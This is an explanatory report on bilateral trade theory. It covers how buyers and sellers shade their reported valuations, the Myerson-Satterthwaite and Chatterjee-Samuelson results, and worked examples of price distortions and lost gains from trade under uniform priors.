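# Truthful reporting of valuations in bilateral trade, and what misreporting does to prices and welfare

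## What do valuation, truthful report and efficient trade mean?

Bilateral trade is the sale of an item by one seller to one buyer. Economists and computer scientists usually study a simple version in which the seller starts with a single indivisible item, and each party knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Whether they trade, and at what price, depends on what they tell each other or an intermediary. Each has a reason to misreport the item's worth to get a better price. Researchers study how misreporting affects prices, whether it destroys any value, and whether a well-designed rule could make honesty the sensible choice.

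The problem goes back to the economist William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which described a public marketing agency that needs honest reports from traders who profit by distorting them. Vickrey found that paying for honesty would cost the agency more than it took in. Two 1983 papers gave the problem its present form. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how a buyer and a seller behave when each submits a sealed offer. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in general no voluntary, unsubsidised rule can both give traders an incentive to report honestly and complete every worthwhile trade.

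### Two valuations and a price

A trader's valuation is a limit price. The seller's valuation, s, is the least the seller would accept for the item. The buyer's valuation, b, is the most the buyer would pay. If the item changes hands at a price p, the seller gives up something worth s to them and receives p, a gain of p − s. The buyer gains b − p. Add the two:

(p − s) + (b − p) = b − s

When we add the buyer's gain, b − p, to the seller's gain, p − s, the price p cancels. The sum, b − s, is the gains from trade, which exist only if the item is sold. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), on that year's economics award to the founders of this field, gives the same calculation for Erika, who may sell her piano to Peter.

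Suppose the seller's valuation is $30 and the buyer's is $70, so a sale is worth $40 to the pair. At a price of $35, the seller gains $5 and the buyer $35. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5. Raising the price from $35 to $65 transfers $30 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total gain at $40. Vickrey noted that for indivisible items in general, a range of prices leads to the same best allocation but different distributions of income. Here the range runs from s = $30 to b = $70.

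At a price outside that range, the two gains still sum to $40, but one of the two is worse off than without the trade. At $80, the buyer would be $10 worse off and would refuse, so there would be no sale and no $40 gain. A price can reduce the total gain by preventing a good trade, but a high or low price that both accept leaves the total unchanged.

If the seller's valuation is instead $70 and the buyer's $30, the item is already with the person who values it more. A sale at $50 would leave each of them $20 worse off, and a sale at any price would leave them $40 worse off in total. Trade is therefore efficient if the item goes to the buyer when the buyer values it more than the seller does, and stays with the seller otherwise. Whether the price in the first example is $35 or $65 may matter a great deal for fairness, but it doesn't affect efficiency, because the price only determines how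 the buyer and seller split the $40 gain.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the seller as to the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that both traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money, and nearly all the results in this field rely on the same assumption.

### What each trader knows, and the running example

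Valuations are private information. If everybody knew s and b, the two traders could see at once whether a sale was worthwhile and would only have to agree on a price. Instead, each trader has a prior about the other's valuation, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about it. Vickrey, writing about bidders in an auction, compared the situation to a parlour game in which each player draws a card (the valuation) from a deck whose composition everyone knows (the prior), looks at it, and keeps it hidden.

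The standard model also assumes that the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. It further assumes that learning the seller's valuation would not change the buyer's own. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in their survey, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, that used cars violate this second assumption, because the seller may know things about the car's reliability that would change what a buyer is willing to pay.

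The rest of this report uses one example, in which the seller's and buyer's valuations are independent and each is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. Myerson and Satterthwaite used the same example on a scale from 0 to 1, and it has been the field's standard test case since.

Before asking what real traders would achieve, it helps to know what they could achieve at best. Imagine someone who sees both cards and moves the item exactly when b is greater than s. Economists call this outcome the first-best. By symmetry the buyer has the higher valuation half the time, so trade should happen in half of all meetings. To find what it is worth, take one seller at a time:

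- A seller with a valuation of $80 meets a buyer with a higher one in a fifth of cases. That buyer's valuation is $90 on average, so the gain is $10 on average, and the expected gain over all meetings is a fifth of $10, or $2.
- A seller with a valuation of $50 meets a higher buyer half the time, with an average gain of $25. The expected gain is $12.50.
- A seller with a valuation of $0 should always sell, for an expected gain of $50.

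If the seller's valuation is s, the chance of a worthwhile trade is (100 − s)/100 and the average gain when there is one is (100 − s)/2, so the expected gain is (100 − s)²/200. Averaging that over every s from 0 to 100 gives 100/6, or $16.67. A quicker way to get the same number is to note that the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's half the time, and the gap is then $33.33 on average.

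In the running example, the first-best benchmark is trade in half of all meetings, with expected gains of $16.67 per meeting. If a buyer who values the good at $51 fails to agree with a seller who values it at $49, $2 is lost; if the values are $90 and $10, $80 is lost. A rule that misses many trades with small gains can therefore do better than one that misses a few with large gains, and the usual measure of a rule is the gains it realises in dollars, rather than the number of trades.

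### Welfare and gains from trade

Those dollars can be counted as a share of welfare or of gains from trade, and the two percentages are very different. Welfare is the value of the item to whoever ends up with it. Gains from trade are the increase in welfare over leaving the item with the seller. Expected welfare is therefore the seller's expected value for the item plus the expected gains from trade (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026, *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*). In the running example, the seller values the item at $50 on average and the first-best expected gains from trade are $16.67, so first-best welfare is $66.67.

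If a broker forbids all trade, gains from trade are zero, the worst a sensible rule can do, but welfare is still $50 out of a possible $66.67, or 75 per cent. A rule that realised $12.50 of the possible $16.67 in gains from trade would score 75 per cent on that measure and just under 94 per cent on welfare. For any given pair of priors, the same rule is best on both measures, because welfare is gains from trade plus a fixed amount available without trade, here $50. But a claim that a rule "achieves 90 per cent of the optimum" means little unless the reader knows which optimum is meant, and the percentage will nearly always be higher for welfare.

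### Rules that ask for reports

Nobody sees both traders' valuations, so a broker, a third party who runs the trade, has to ask for them. A mechanism is a rule that turns what the traders say into a decision to trade and a set of payments. The idea is due to Leonid Hurwicz. The Nobel Prize account describes a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages, perhaps to a central point, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In the simplest kind, each trader's message is a stated valuation, called the trader's report. A report is truthful if it equals the trader's actual valuation.

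One natural mechanism is the split-the-difference rule, under which the item sells at the price halfway between the two reports if the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller reports $30 and the buyer reports $70, the item sells for $50. This rule would reach the first-best if both traders always told the truth. But each report also affects the price, which tempts the seller to report too high and the buyer to report too low. This misreporting is called shading.

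The revelation principle connects honest reporting with ordinary haggling. Myerson (2007) explains it along these lines in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An equilibrium of a bargaining procedure is a pair of strategies such that neither trader would do better by changing only their own. For any such procedure and equilibrium, a broker could ask both traders for their valuations, work out what each would have done in the original procedure, and do it for them. If both report honestly, the outcome is the same as before. A trader who could gain by lying to the broker could also have gained by changing strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Anything proved about every rule that makes honest reporting an equilibrium therefore also holds for offers and counter-offers.

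### Honesty, participation and the budget

A mechanism is truthful in every case, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if honesty is a trader's best choice whatever the other trader reports. A posted price has this property. Suppose a broker fixes a price of $50 before hearing any reports, and the sale goes ahead if the seller reports at most $50 and the buyer at least $50. A seller whose valuation is $30 but who reports $60 cannot raise the price. The false report only prevents the sale, and the seller loses a $20 gain if the buyer reported at least $50. The seller can work this out without a prior over the buyer's valuation.

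A mechanism is truthful in expectation, or Bayesian incentive compatible, if honesty is a trader's best choice on average, provided the other trader is honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a rule of this kind for the running example. It completes a sale when the buyer's report exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and it sets the price by adding $50 to the sum of the two reports and dividing by three. Consider a seller who places no value on the item (s = 0). Against an honest buyer, reporting $0 brings an expected profit of about $28.13, while reporting $30 brings only $23.63, because the higher price does not make up for the lost sales. Honesty is the seller's best choice as long as she knows only the prior. But if she found out that the buyer had reported $100, she could report $75 and raise the price from $50 to $75 without losing the sale. The rule therefore works only if the broker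 keeps the reports secret and the traders' beliefs match the prior. Any mechanism that is truthful in every case is also truthful in expectation, but this rule shows that the reverse does not hold.

Voluntary participation means that no trader who knows their own valuation, but not the other trader's, expects to lose by taking part. An entry fee of $5 would violate it in the running example. A seller with a valuation of $100 can never sell at a profit, so they would expect to lose $5 and would stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite allow a mechanism in which a trader sometimes loses money, as long as their expected gain is not negative.

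Budget balance means that the buyer's payment covers what the seller receives, with no outside subsidy. A broker who collects $40 from the buyer and pays the seller $70 has to find the other $30 elsewhere. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026), which studies brokers that learn a good rule from past data, imposes budget balance to keep the broker from subsidising the market. Some authors require it in every trade and others only on average. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with independent priors and mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, the largest gains from trade are the same under either version.

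The second-best is the largest average gain from trade that a mechanism can achieve when it has to be truthful in expectation, voluntary and unsubsidised. It can never exceed the first-best, which is $16.67 in the running example.

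## Why does it pay to misreport a valuation?

Under the split-the-difference rule, a seller who adds a dollar to their report raises the price by 50 cents, as long as the sale still goes through. A buyer who takes a dollar off theirs saves 50 cents on the same condition. How much each should misreport depends on how much that increases the risk of losing the sale.

### The rule as a bargaining solution

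Bargaining theory gives a justification for setting the price halfway between the two valuations. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what agreement two people would reach if either could walk away. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the four requirements Nash imposed. The agreement should be efficient, so that no other would make one person better off without hurting the other. Two people in identical positions should gain equally. Changing the units used to measure someone's satisfaction should not change the agreement, and neither should removing options that nobody chose. Nash proved that the only formula that meets all four requirements is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains over walking away.

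For a sale at price p, that product is

(p − s)(b − p)

The two gains add up to b − s at any price, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So p − s = b − p, which gives p = (s + b)/2. If the valuations are $30 and $70, the product is 20 × 20 = 400 at a price of $50 and 10 × 30 = 300 at a price of $40.

The fourth requirement is controversial, but the midpoint doesn't depend on it. When two risk-neutral people divide a sum of money, their positions are symmetrical, so efficiency and equal treatment are enough to determine the midpoint. The best-known rival formula, from Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives the same price.

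Nash's formula requires the true valuations, but a broker has only the reports. When a broker uses the reports instead, the traders are playing the sealed-offer game of Chatterjee and Samuelson, and each can try to influence the price by misreporting.

### The best report against an honest buyer

Suppose the seller in the running example has a valuation of $20 and, for now, that the buyer is honest. The buyer's report is then equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the seller also reports honestly, the item sells in 80 per cent of meetings. The buyers who trade report $60 on average, so the average price is $40. The seller gains $20 per sale on average, or $16 per meeting.

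If the seller reports some other amount r, the item sells with probability (100 − r)/100. The buyers who trade report (100 + r)/2 on average, and the average price is halfway between that and r, or (100 + 3r)/4. The seller's expected profit is therefore

(100 − r)/100 × [(100 + 3r)/4 − s]

For the seller at $20, this works out as follows.

| Seller's report | Chance of a sale | Average price | Expected profit per meeting |
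|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (honest) | 80% | $40.00 | $16.00 |
| $30 | 70% | $47.50 | $19.25 |
| $40 | 60% | $55.00 | $21.00 |
| $46.67 | 53% | $60.00 | $21.33 |
| $60 | 40% | $70.00 | $20.00 |
| $80 | 20% | $85.00 | $13.00 |

The seller's best report is $46.67, more than twice the true valuation. Even reporting $60 gives the seller a higher expected profit than reporting truthfully, although it halves the chance of a sale.

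To find the best report for any seller, consider the effect of adding one more dollar to r. The price rises by 50 cents in every sale that still happens, and the chance of a sale is (100 − r)/100. Against that, the seller loses the buyers whose reports lie within a dollar above r. The chance of meeting one is 1/100, and each would have paid about r, for a profit of r − s. The seller should keep going until the two effects balance:

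(100 − r)/2 = r − s, so r = (100 + 2s)/3

At an honest report, r equals s and the right-hand side is zero. If the seller exaggerates slightly, the only sales lost are to buyers who would have paid barely more than the item is worth to the seller. Losing those sales costs almost nothing, while every remaining sale brings a higher price. A slight exaggeration therefore always raises the expected profit of a seller who has any chance of a profitable sale. In this example the best exaggeration is a third of the distance between the seller's valuation and $100. By the same reasoning, a buyer facing an honest seller should report two thirds of b.

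With a different prior the balance falls elsewhere. Let F(r) be the probability that the buyer's report is below r, and f(r) the probability density at r. The price effect is then worth [1 − F(r)]/2 and the lost sales cost (r − s)f(r), so the best report satisfies

r = s + [1 − F(r)]/2f(r)

A seller who believes that most buyers are well above r, and few are close to it, should exaggerate a lot.

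The one-half in these formulas is the weight of the seller's report in the price. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, study a general version in which the price is k times the buyer's report plus (1 − k) times the seller's. Raising k weakens the seller's incentive to exaggerate and strengthens the buyer's incentive to shade. If k is 1, the buyer's report alone sets the price, and the seller has no reason to exaggerate. But the buyer saves a full dollar for each dollar of shading, and the best report against an honest seller is half of b.

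### When both traders shade

A seller who reports $46.67 assumes that the buyer is honest, but we have just seen that the buyer has no reason to be. If every buyer reported two thirds of b, no bid would exceed $66.67, so a seller should take that limit into account.

Suppose the bids are evenly spread up to a highest bid M. The seller's calculation is the same as before with M in place of 100, so the best ask is (M + 2s)/3. Similarly, if the lowest ask is A, the buyer's best bid is (2b + A)/3. We can now follow the two traders as they adjust to each other:

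- When the highest bid is $66.67, sellers ask two thirds of s plus $22.22.
- The lowest ask is then $22.22, and buyers bid two thirds of b plus $7.41.
- The highest bid is now $74.07, and sellers ask two thirds of s plus $24.69.

The changes shrink quickly. To find where they stop, note that the lowest ask comes from the seller with a valuation of $0, so A = M/3. The highest bid comes from the buyer at $100, so M = (200 + A)/3. Solving the two equations gives M = $75 and A = $25, and the strategies are

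seller's ask = (2/3)s + $25

buyer's bid = (2/3)b + $8.33

This is the linear equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found. The derivation assumed evenly spread offers, which is consistent with the result because straight-line strategies produce evenly spread offers when valuations are evenly spread.

We can check it with the seller at $20, who now asks $38.33. A buyer bids at least that much if b is $45 or more, which happens 55 per cent of the time. The average price when they trade is $47.50, so the seller's expected gain is $15.13 per meeting. Asking $5 more or $5 less would reduce that to $14.84, and an honest report of $20 would reduce it to about $11.30. By symmetry, the buyer at $80 bids $61.67 and also expects to gain $15.13.

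No bid is higher than $75 and no ask is lower than $25, so sellers with valuations above $75 and buyers with valuations below $25 never trade. The formulas have a seller at $90 ask $85, less than their valuation, which is harmless only because no buyer bids that much. These sellers and buyers lose nothing by being honest, and Gresik (2005), in *The Effect of Affiliation on Equilibrium Strategies in k-Double Auctions*, considers only equilibria in which they report truthfully. Among the rest, the traders with the most to gain from a sale misreport the most. A seller at $0 adds $25 to their valuation, a seller at $60 adds $5, and a seller at $75 adds nothing.

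Mutual shading is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because some sellers do better when both sides shade than when both are honest. A seller with a valuation of $20 expects to gain $16 under mutual honesty and $15.13 in the linear equilibrium, where both sides shade. But a seller with a valuation of $0 expects $25 under mutual honesty and $28.13 in the equilibrium. Sellers with valuations below about $14.60 prefer mutual shading, so mutual honesty would not be in everyone's interest even if it could be enforced.

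If both traders use these strategies, the item sells when b is at least $25 more than s, at a price of (s + b + 50)/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite's honest rule has the same terms, and its broker in effect does the shading for the traders. They also proved that, with these priors, no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure has higher expected gains from trade than the linear equilibrium.

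### The rival equilibria

The linear strategies are an equilibrium, but nothing so far shows that traders would settle on them. It is also an equilibrium for every seller to ask $100 and every buyer to bid $0. Nothing sells, and no trader can do better by changing only their own offer, because a seller who lowered their ask to meet the bid would be giving the item away.

Or suppose both sides expect the price to be $50. Sellers below $50 ask exactly $50, buyers above $50 bid exactly $50, and the others make offers that can't succeed. A seller who asked for more would find no bid that high, and a seller who asked for less would only lower the price. The expected gains from trade are $12.50 per meeting, compared with $14.06 in the linear equilibrium. The same argument works for any other price. If everyone expects $90, few buyers will pay it and the expected gains are only $4.50. As the expected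 price approaches $100, the gains approach zero.

Equilibria can also have several steps. Suppose sellers with valuations up to $30 ask $40, those from $30 to $60 ask $60, and the rest ask $100. Buyers with valuations of $70 or more bid $60, those from $40 to $70 bid $40, and the rest bid $0. A seller at $20 expects to gain $15 from asking $40 and $12 from asking $60, so they ask $40. A seller at $30 expects $9 from either, so the switch comes there. Expected gains from trade in this equilibrium are $13.50.

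Leininger, Linhart and Radner studied how large the set of equilibria is when both priors are uniform in a 1987 working paper, *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. Their 1989 journal article, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, describes two infinite families of equilibria, one of step functions like these and one of smooth strategies. The gains from trade range from the second-best down to zero, and they found a similar situation with other independent priors.

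The smooth family comes from the same balance of price against lost sales. Let σ(x) be the valuation of the seller who asks x, and β(x) the valuation of the buyer who bids x. In the running example, two equations must hold at every offer x at which trade is possible:

(100 − β)/2 = (x − σ)β′

σ/2 = (β − x)σ′

Here β′ and σ′ are the rates at which the valuations change with x. The left side of each equation is the gain from a better price, and the right side is the profit on the trades lost by pushing further. Satterthwaite and Williams start from a seller's valuation, an offer and a buyer's valuation, in ascending order, and use the equations to trace out the rest of the strategies from that point. Gresik plots a curved equilibrium in which a seller with a valuation of $10 and a buyer with a valuation of $40 both report $20 and trade. In the linear equilibrium the same seller asks $31.67,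 the same buyer bids $35, and they trade at a much higher price. A starting point takes three numbers, and each equilibrium is a curve through such points, which is why *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) refers to a two-parameter family.

In equilibrium, each trader's report is a best response to the other's strategy, but the theory doesn't identify which pair of strategies to expect, so prices are hard to predict. Leininger and colleagues concluded that equilibrium theory gave no basis for recommending the procedure in practice, and they called this "a strong indictment" of the theory of equilibrium with incomplete information as it then stood. Satterthwaite and Williams added that for almost all priors no equilibrium reaches the second-best, so the uniform case, in which one does, is an exception.

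The linear equilibrium still stands out because it is simple, has the highest expected gains, and roughly matches how subjects behaved in the laboratory experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. Computer searches also give it some support. Of two learning algorithms tested in *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*, one found the linear equilibrium, while the other also found step functions. None of this proves that traders in a new setting would coordinate on it.

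The direction of misreporting is much easier to predict than its size. A seller who reports less than their valuation lowers the price of every sale they would have made anyway, and makes any extra sales at a loss. Truthful reporting is at least as good for the seller whatever the buyer does, so a sensible seller who misreports will overstate their valuation. By the same reasoning, a sensible buyer who misreports will understate theirs.

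### Misreporting attitudes to risk

Research on misreporting under Nash's formula began with traders who lie about their attitude to risk rather than their valuations. Suppose everyone knows that the valuations are $30 and $70, so there is $40 to divide, but each trader's attitude to risk is private. A risk-neutral trader's satisfaction equals the gain in dollars. A risk-averse trader's might equal the square root of the gain, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last, and this trader would prefer a certain $20 to a coin toss between $0 and $40. The broker asks each trader which description fits, then sets the price that maximises the product of their satisfactions according to those reports. The resulting prices are as follows.

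| | Buyer reports risk-neutral | Buyer reports risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller reports risk-neutral** | $50.00 | $56.67 |
| **Seller reports risk-averse** | $43.33 | $50.00 |

Nash's formula favours the trader who appears less afraid of losing the deal. When a risk-averse seller and a risk-neutral buyer trade at $50, lowering the price by a dollar reduces the seller's satisfaction by about 2.5 per cent and increases the buyer's by 5 per cent, so the product of the two rises. The seller gets $6.67 more by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the buyer reports. Kıbrıs does the same calculation for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country applying to join.

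Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established the general result for two people dividing a single good. They assumed that everybody knows each person wants more of the good, and that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. Each person then does best to report being risk neutral, whatever the other reports, and they divide the good equally. In the example, the price is then $50.

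So lying about risk aversion, unlike lying about valuations, has a single predictable outcome. It also never destroys the $40 gain from trade, because both traders still prefer any price between $30 and $70 to no deal, however risk-averse they claim to be. But this removes the only thing that restrained the seller in the running example, the fear of losing the sale, so traders misreport their risk aversion as much as the rules allow.

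Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removed Crawford and Varian's restriction and let people claim to enjoy risk. If the claims are so extreme that Nash's formula no longer applies, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Any efficient division that both people like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium, instead of only one, and a person who can commit to a report first can choose among them. With a truly risk-averse seller and a risk-neutral buyer, the price can be anything from $40 to $50, whereas honest reports would give $43.33. The seller may therefore end up worse off than under honesty, which can't happen under the restriction.

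### Misreporting tastes

With several goods to divide, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, allowed this by letting each person report any increasing utility function that was not risk-loving.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten apples and ten pears. Ann likes apples more and Ben likes pears more. If each started with half of everything and could trade apples for pears one for one, suppose Ann would choose 7.5 apples and 2.5 pears, and Ben the reverse. Their choices add up to exactly ten apples and ten pears, and economists call the result an equal-income competitive allocation.

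Suppose they report their tastes to an arbitrator who uses Nash's formula, and both falsely claim to care only about the number of pieces of fruit. Given those reports, all divisions that give each of them ten pieces are equally good, and the tie-breaking rule lets them settle on the one above. Ann cannot gain by changing her report. Nash's formula always gives each person at least half the satisfaction they claim they would get from having everything. Since Ben claims to care only about the number of pieces, he receives at least ten whatever Ann reports. That leaves at most ten for her, and she already has the ten she likes best. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

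Sobel proved this generally. For Nash's formula and a class of others, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's, every such allocation, calculated from people's true tastes, is an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. Conversely, Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that if both people report straight-line utilities like Ann's and Ben's, equilibrium leads only to such allocations. Kıbrıs extended the result to people who start with goods of their own, which is closer to trade.

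The reassuring conclusion depends on the straight-line reports. In Crawford and Varian's case, one report is best whatever the other person does, but that isn't true here, and Sobel gave an example of an equilibrium with reports that aren't straight lines. Kıbrıs notes that outcomes after manipulation can be inefficient.

Sobel's equilibria also require each person to anticipate the other's report, because each report is a best response to the other's actual report. The buyer and seller in the running example can't do that. If they could, a seller at $30 and a buyer at $70 might both report $60 and trade at that price, and neither could gain by changing their report. The misreports would move the price without preventing the sale. But a seller who knows only the prior has to choose one ask for every buyer they might meet. In the linear equilibrium, the seller at $20 asks $38.33, and when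 the buyer turns out to be at $40 and bids $35, they lose a sale worth $20 to the pair.

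## How far do misreports move the price, and when do they destroy value?

The seller at $20 overstated their valuation by $18.33, and the buyer at $40 understated theirs by $5. Together the two misreports came to $23.33, which was more than the $20 gap between the valuations, so the sale failed. In general, suppose the seller overstates by x and the buyer understates by y. Under the split-the-difference rule the price is halfway between s + x and b − y, or

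(s + b)/2 + (x − y)/2

and the sale goes ahead only if

b − s ≥ x + y

The price depends on the difference between the two misreports, and whether the sale happens depends on their sum. Two large misreports of equal size leave the price the same as under truthful reporting, but they can easily prevent the sale.

### The price discrepancy

The price discrepancy is the gap between the price that a rule sets from the actual reports and the price that the same rule would set from the true valuations. Here it is (x − y)/2. In the linear equilibrium the seller adds 25 − s/3 to their valuation and the buyer takes (b − 25)/3 off theirs, so the price is (s + b + 50)/3 and the discrepancy is

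(s + b + 50)/3 − (s + b)/2 = (100 − s − b)/6

Shading moves every price a third of the way towards $50. If the price under honest reports would be $30, it becomes $36.67, and if it would be $80, it becomes $70. The seller gains when the valuations add up to less than $100, and the buyer gains when they add up to more. The seller shades more than the buyer when both valuations are low, and less when both are high.

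Here are six pairs of traders, all of whom ought to trade.

| Seller's valuation | Buyer's valuation | Honest price | Equilibrium price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25 | $12.50 | $25.00 | $0 |
| $10 | $50 | $30.00 | $36.67 | $0 |
| $25 | $75 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |
| $75 | $100 | $87.50 | $75.00 | $0 |
| $45 | $60 | $52.50 | no sale | $15 |
| $40 | $60 | $50.00 | no sale | $20 |

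In the second row, the seller asks $31.67, the buyer bids $41.67, and they trade at $36.67. Honest reports would have given each of them a gain of $20. Instead, the seller gains $26.67 and the buyer $13.33, but the total is still $40. In the fifth row, the seller asks $55 and the buyer bids $48.33, so they don't trade, and the $15 that the sale was worth is lost.

The first and fourth rows show the largest possible discrepancy, $12.50, which leaves the buyer with no gain in the first and the seller with none in the fourth. Most discrepancies are much smaller. The average is $4.17, in trades with an average joint gain of $50. Upward and downward movements are equally common, so the average price of a completed sale is $50, the same as if those pairs had all reported honestly.

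### The cost of the lost trades

In equilibrium, a sale happens only when the buyer values the good at least $25 more than the seller does. The buyer values it more in half of all meetings, but by $25 or more in only 28.1 per cent. In those meetings the gap ranges from $25 to $100, and because small gaps are more common than large ones, it averages $50, a third of the way up the range. Expected gains from trade are therefore 28.1 per cent of $50, or $14.06 per meeting, compared with $16.67 in the first-best. Misreporting destroys $2.60 per meeting, or 15.6 per cent of the available gains.

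Shading prevents 44 per cent of worthwhile sales but destroys less than 16 per cent of the gains, because the sales that fail are the least valuable ones, which would have been worth $11.90 on average. Welfare falls by only 3.9 per cent, from $66.67 to $64.06, which is the second-best for these priors.

MIT OpenCourseWare's game theory notes, *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, explain that two traders can walk away from a $15 gain because they don't know it exists when it is below the threshold. They could find out afterwards, because anyone who knows the equilibrium strategies can work back from a failed ask of $55 and a failed bid of $48.33 to valuations of $45 and $60. The loss is permanent only because the sealed-offer rule allows no second attempt. If the traders expected one, they would make different first offers, since an offer that reveals a trader's valuation weakens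 their position in the next round.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1984) models a seller who can keep making offers until the buyer accepts one. Delay reduces the value of a deal to both traders. A seller with a low valuation expects a large gain and is in a hurry, while a seller with a high valuation can prove it by making high offers that postpone agreement. With uniform priors, traders who expect large gains settle early and those who expect small gains settle late. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent, a sale worth $40 is worth only $32.40 when the traders agree in the third round. Value is lost because sales happen late instead of never happening, and in neither case does the final price show how much was lost.

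### Private gain and joint loss

Comparing three cases in the running example shows who loses from misreporting. In the first, both traders are honest. In the second, the buyer is honest and the seller uses the best reply from the previous section, asking (100 + 2s)/3. In the third, both play the linear equilibrium. The figures are average gains per meeting, calculated before either trader knows their valuation.

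| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Meetings that end in a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 | 50.0% |
| Only the seller shades | $11.11 | $3.70 | $14.81 | 33.3% |
| Both shade, in equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 | 28.1% |

A seller who starts shading against an honest buyer gains $2.78 and costs the buyer $4.63. In the sales that still happen, the higher price transfers $3.70 from buyer to seller. The sales that fail would have been worth $1.85 per meeting, and since an honest price divides each gain equally, the seller and the buyer lose 93 cents each. The seller receives the whole benefit of the higher price but bears only half the loss from the failed sales, so they shade even though the pair would do best with no shading.

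The buyer won't stay honest, because the best reply to this seller is to bid two thirds of b plus $11.11, which raises the buyer's gain from $3.70 to $4.94. That bid also cuts the seller's gain to $7.41 and the total to $12.35, the lowest so far. The seller then does better to ask for a little less, and the adjustments lead back to the equilibrium, where each trader gets $7.03. On average, shading leaves each trader $1.30 per meeting worse off than honesty would, so both would gladly sign a binding promise of honesty before learning their valuations.

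Averages hide how differently mutual shading affects traders. A seller who values the item at $0 gains from mutual shading. A seller who values it at $50 has an expected gain of $6.25 if both traders are honest, but only half that, $3.13, in equilibrium. Sellers with valuations above $75 lose their entire expected gain, though it was small because few buyers value the item more than they do.

In the running example, the pair does better with one honest trader than with none, with a total of $14.81 against $14.06, but this isn't true in general. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, analyse a split-the-difference setting in which the seller's valuation is either $10 or $70 and the buyer's is either $30 or $90, each with probability one half. In one equilibrium, the $10 seller and the $30 buyer both offer $30, and the $70 seller and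 the $90 buyer both offer $70. Every pair then trades except the $70 seller and the $30 buyer, and that seller values the good more than the buyer does.

Now suppose some traders always report honestly. The $30 buyer made no profit at a price of $30, so they had nothing to lose by bidding less. Once some $10 sellers ask for only $10, the buyer can bid $10 and make a $20 profit on each of them. But this bid is too low for the $10 sellers who still ask $30, and those sales fail. A strategic trader may therefore give up worthwhile sales to exploit honest traders. Possajennikov and Saran prove that with these valuations any proportion of honest traders, however small, rules out a fully efficient equilibrium.

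### Why the price doesn't reveal the loss

Without honest traders, misreports in the same example change prices but do not reduce the pair's total gain in any meeting. Honest reports would give prices of $20, $50 and $80 for the three worthwhile pairs, while the equilibrium prices are $30, $50 and $70.

In the running example, by contrast, the seller values the good at $40 but asks $51.67, and the buyer values it at $60 but bids $48.33. The ask exceeds the bid, so there is no sale and the $20 gain from trade is lost. The midpoint of the two offers is $50, the same as the honest price, but the price discrepancy is undefined because there is no actual price. Anyone who looks only at completed sales misses all of the welfare loss.

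*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) provides figures that show whether the discrepancies in completed sales can be used to estimate how many other sales failed, although the paper uses them for a different purpose. It replaces equilibrium with a model of traders who think only a step or two ahead. A level-1 trader assumes that the other side's offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and a level-2 trader assumes that the other side is level-1. Level-1 traders are too optimistic about the offers they will face. The seller asks two thirds of s plus $33.33 and the buyer bids two thirds of b, so each misreports by $8.33 more than in equilibrium.

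Because both sides add the same amount, the difference between the misreports doesn't change, and any sale that still happens has the same price, (s + b + 50)/3. A seller at $10 and a buyer at $70 trade at $43.33 whether they are level-1 traders or equilibrium traders. But the sum of the misreports is $16.67 larger than in equilibrium, so level-1 traders need a gap of $50 between their valuations to trade. They trade in only 12.5 per cent of meetings and realise gains of $8.33 per meeting, half of the possible gains. Level-2 traders expect tough offers and shade less than equilibrium traders. Apart from some pairs with extreme valuations, they also trade at (s + b + 50)/3, but they need a gap of only $16.67 and realise a little over 90 per cent of the possible gains.

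Even if we knew the size of the misreports themselves, we couldn't read the loss straight off them, because the two don't grow in proportion. Let g be the smallest gap at which a pair can agree. When g is small, the number of failed sales is roughly proportional to g, and the average value of a failed sale is about half of g. Multiply the two and the loss grows with the square of g. In the running example it is

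g²/200 − g³/30,000

dollars per meeting, which comes to $0.47 when g is $10 and $1.73 when g is $20. Doubling the gap almost quadruples the loss.

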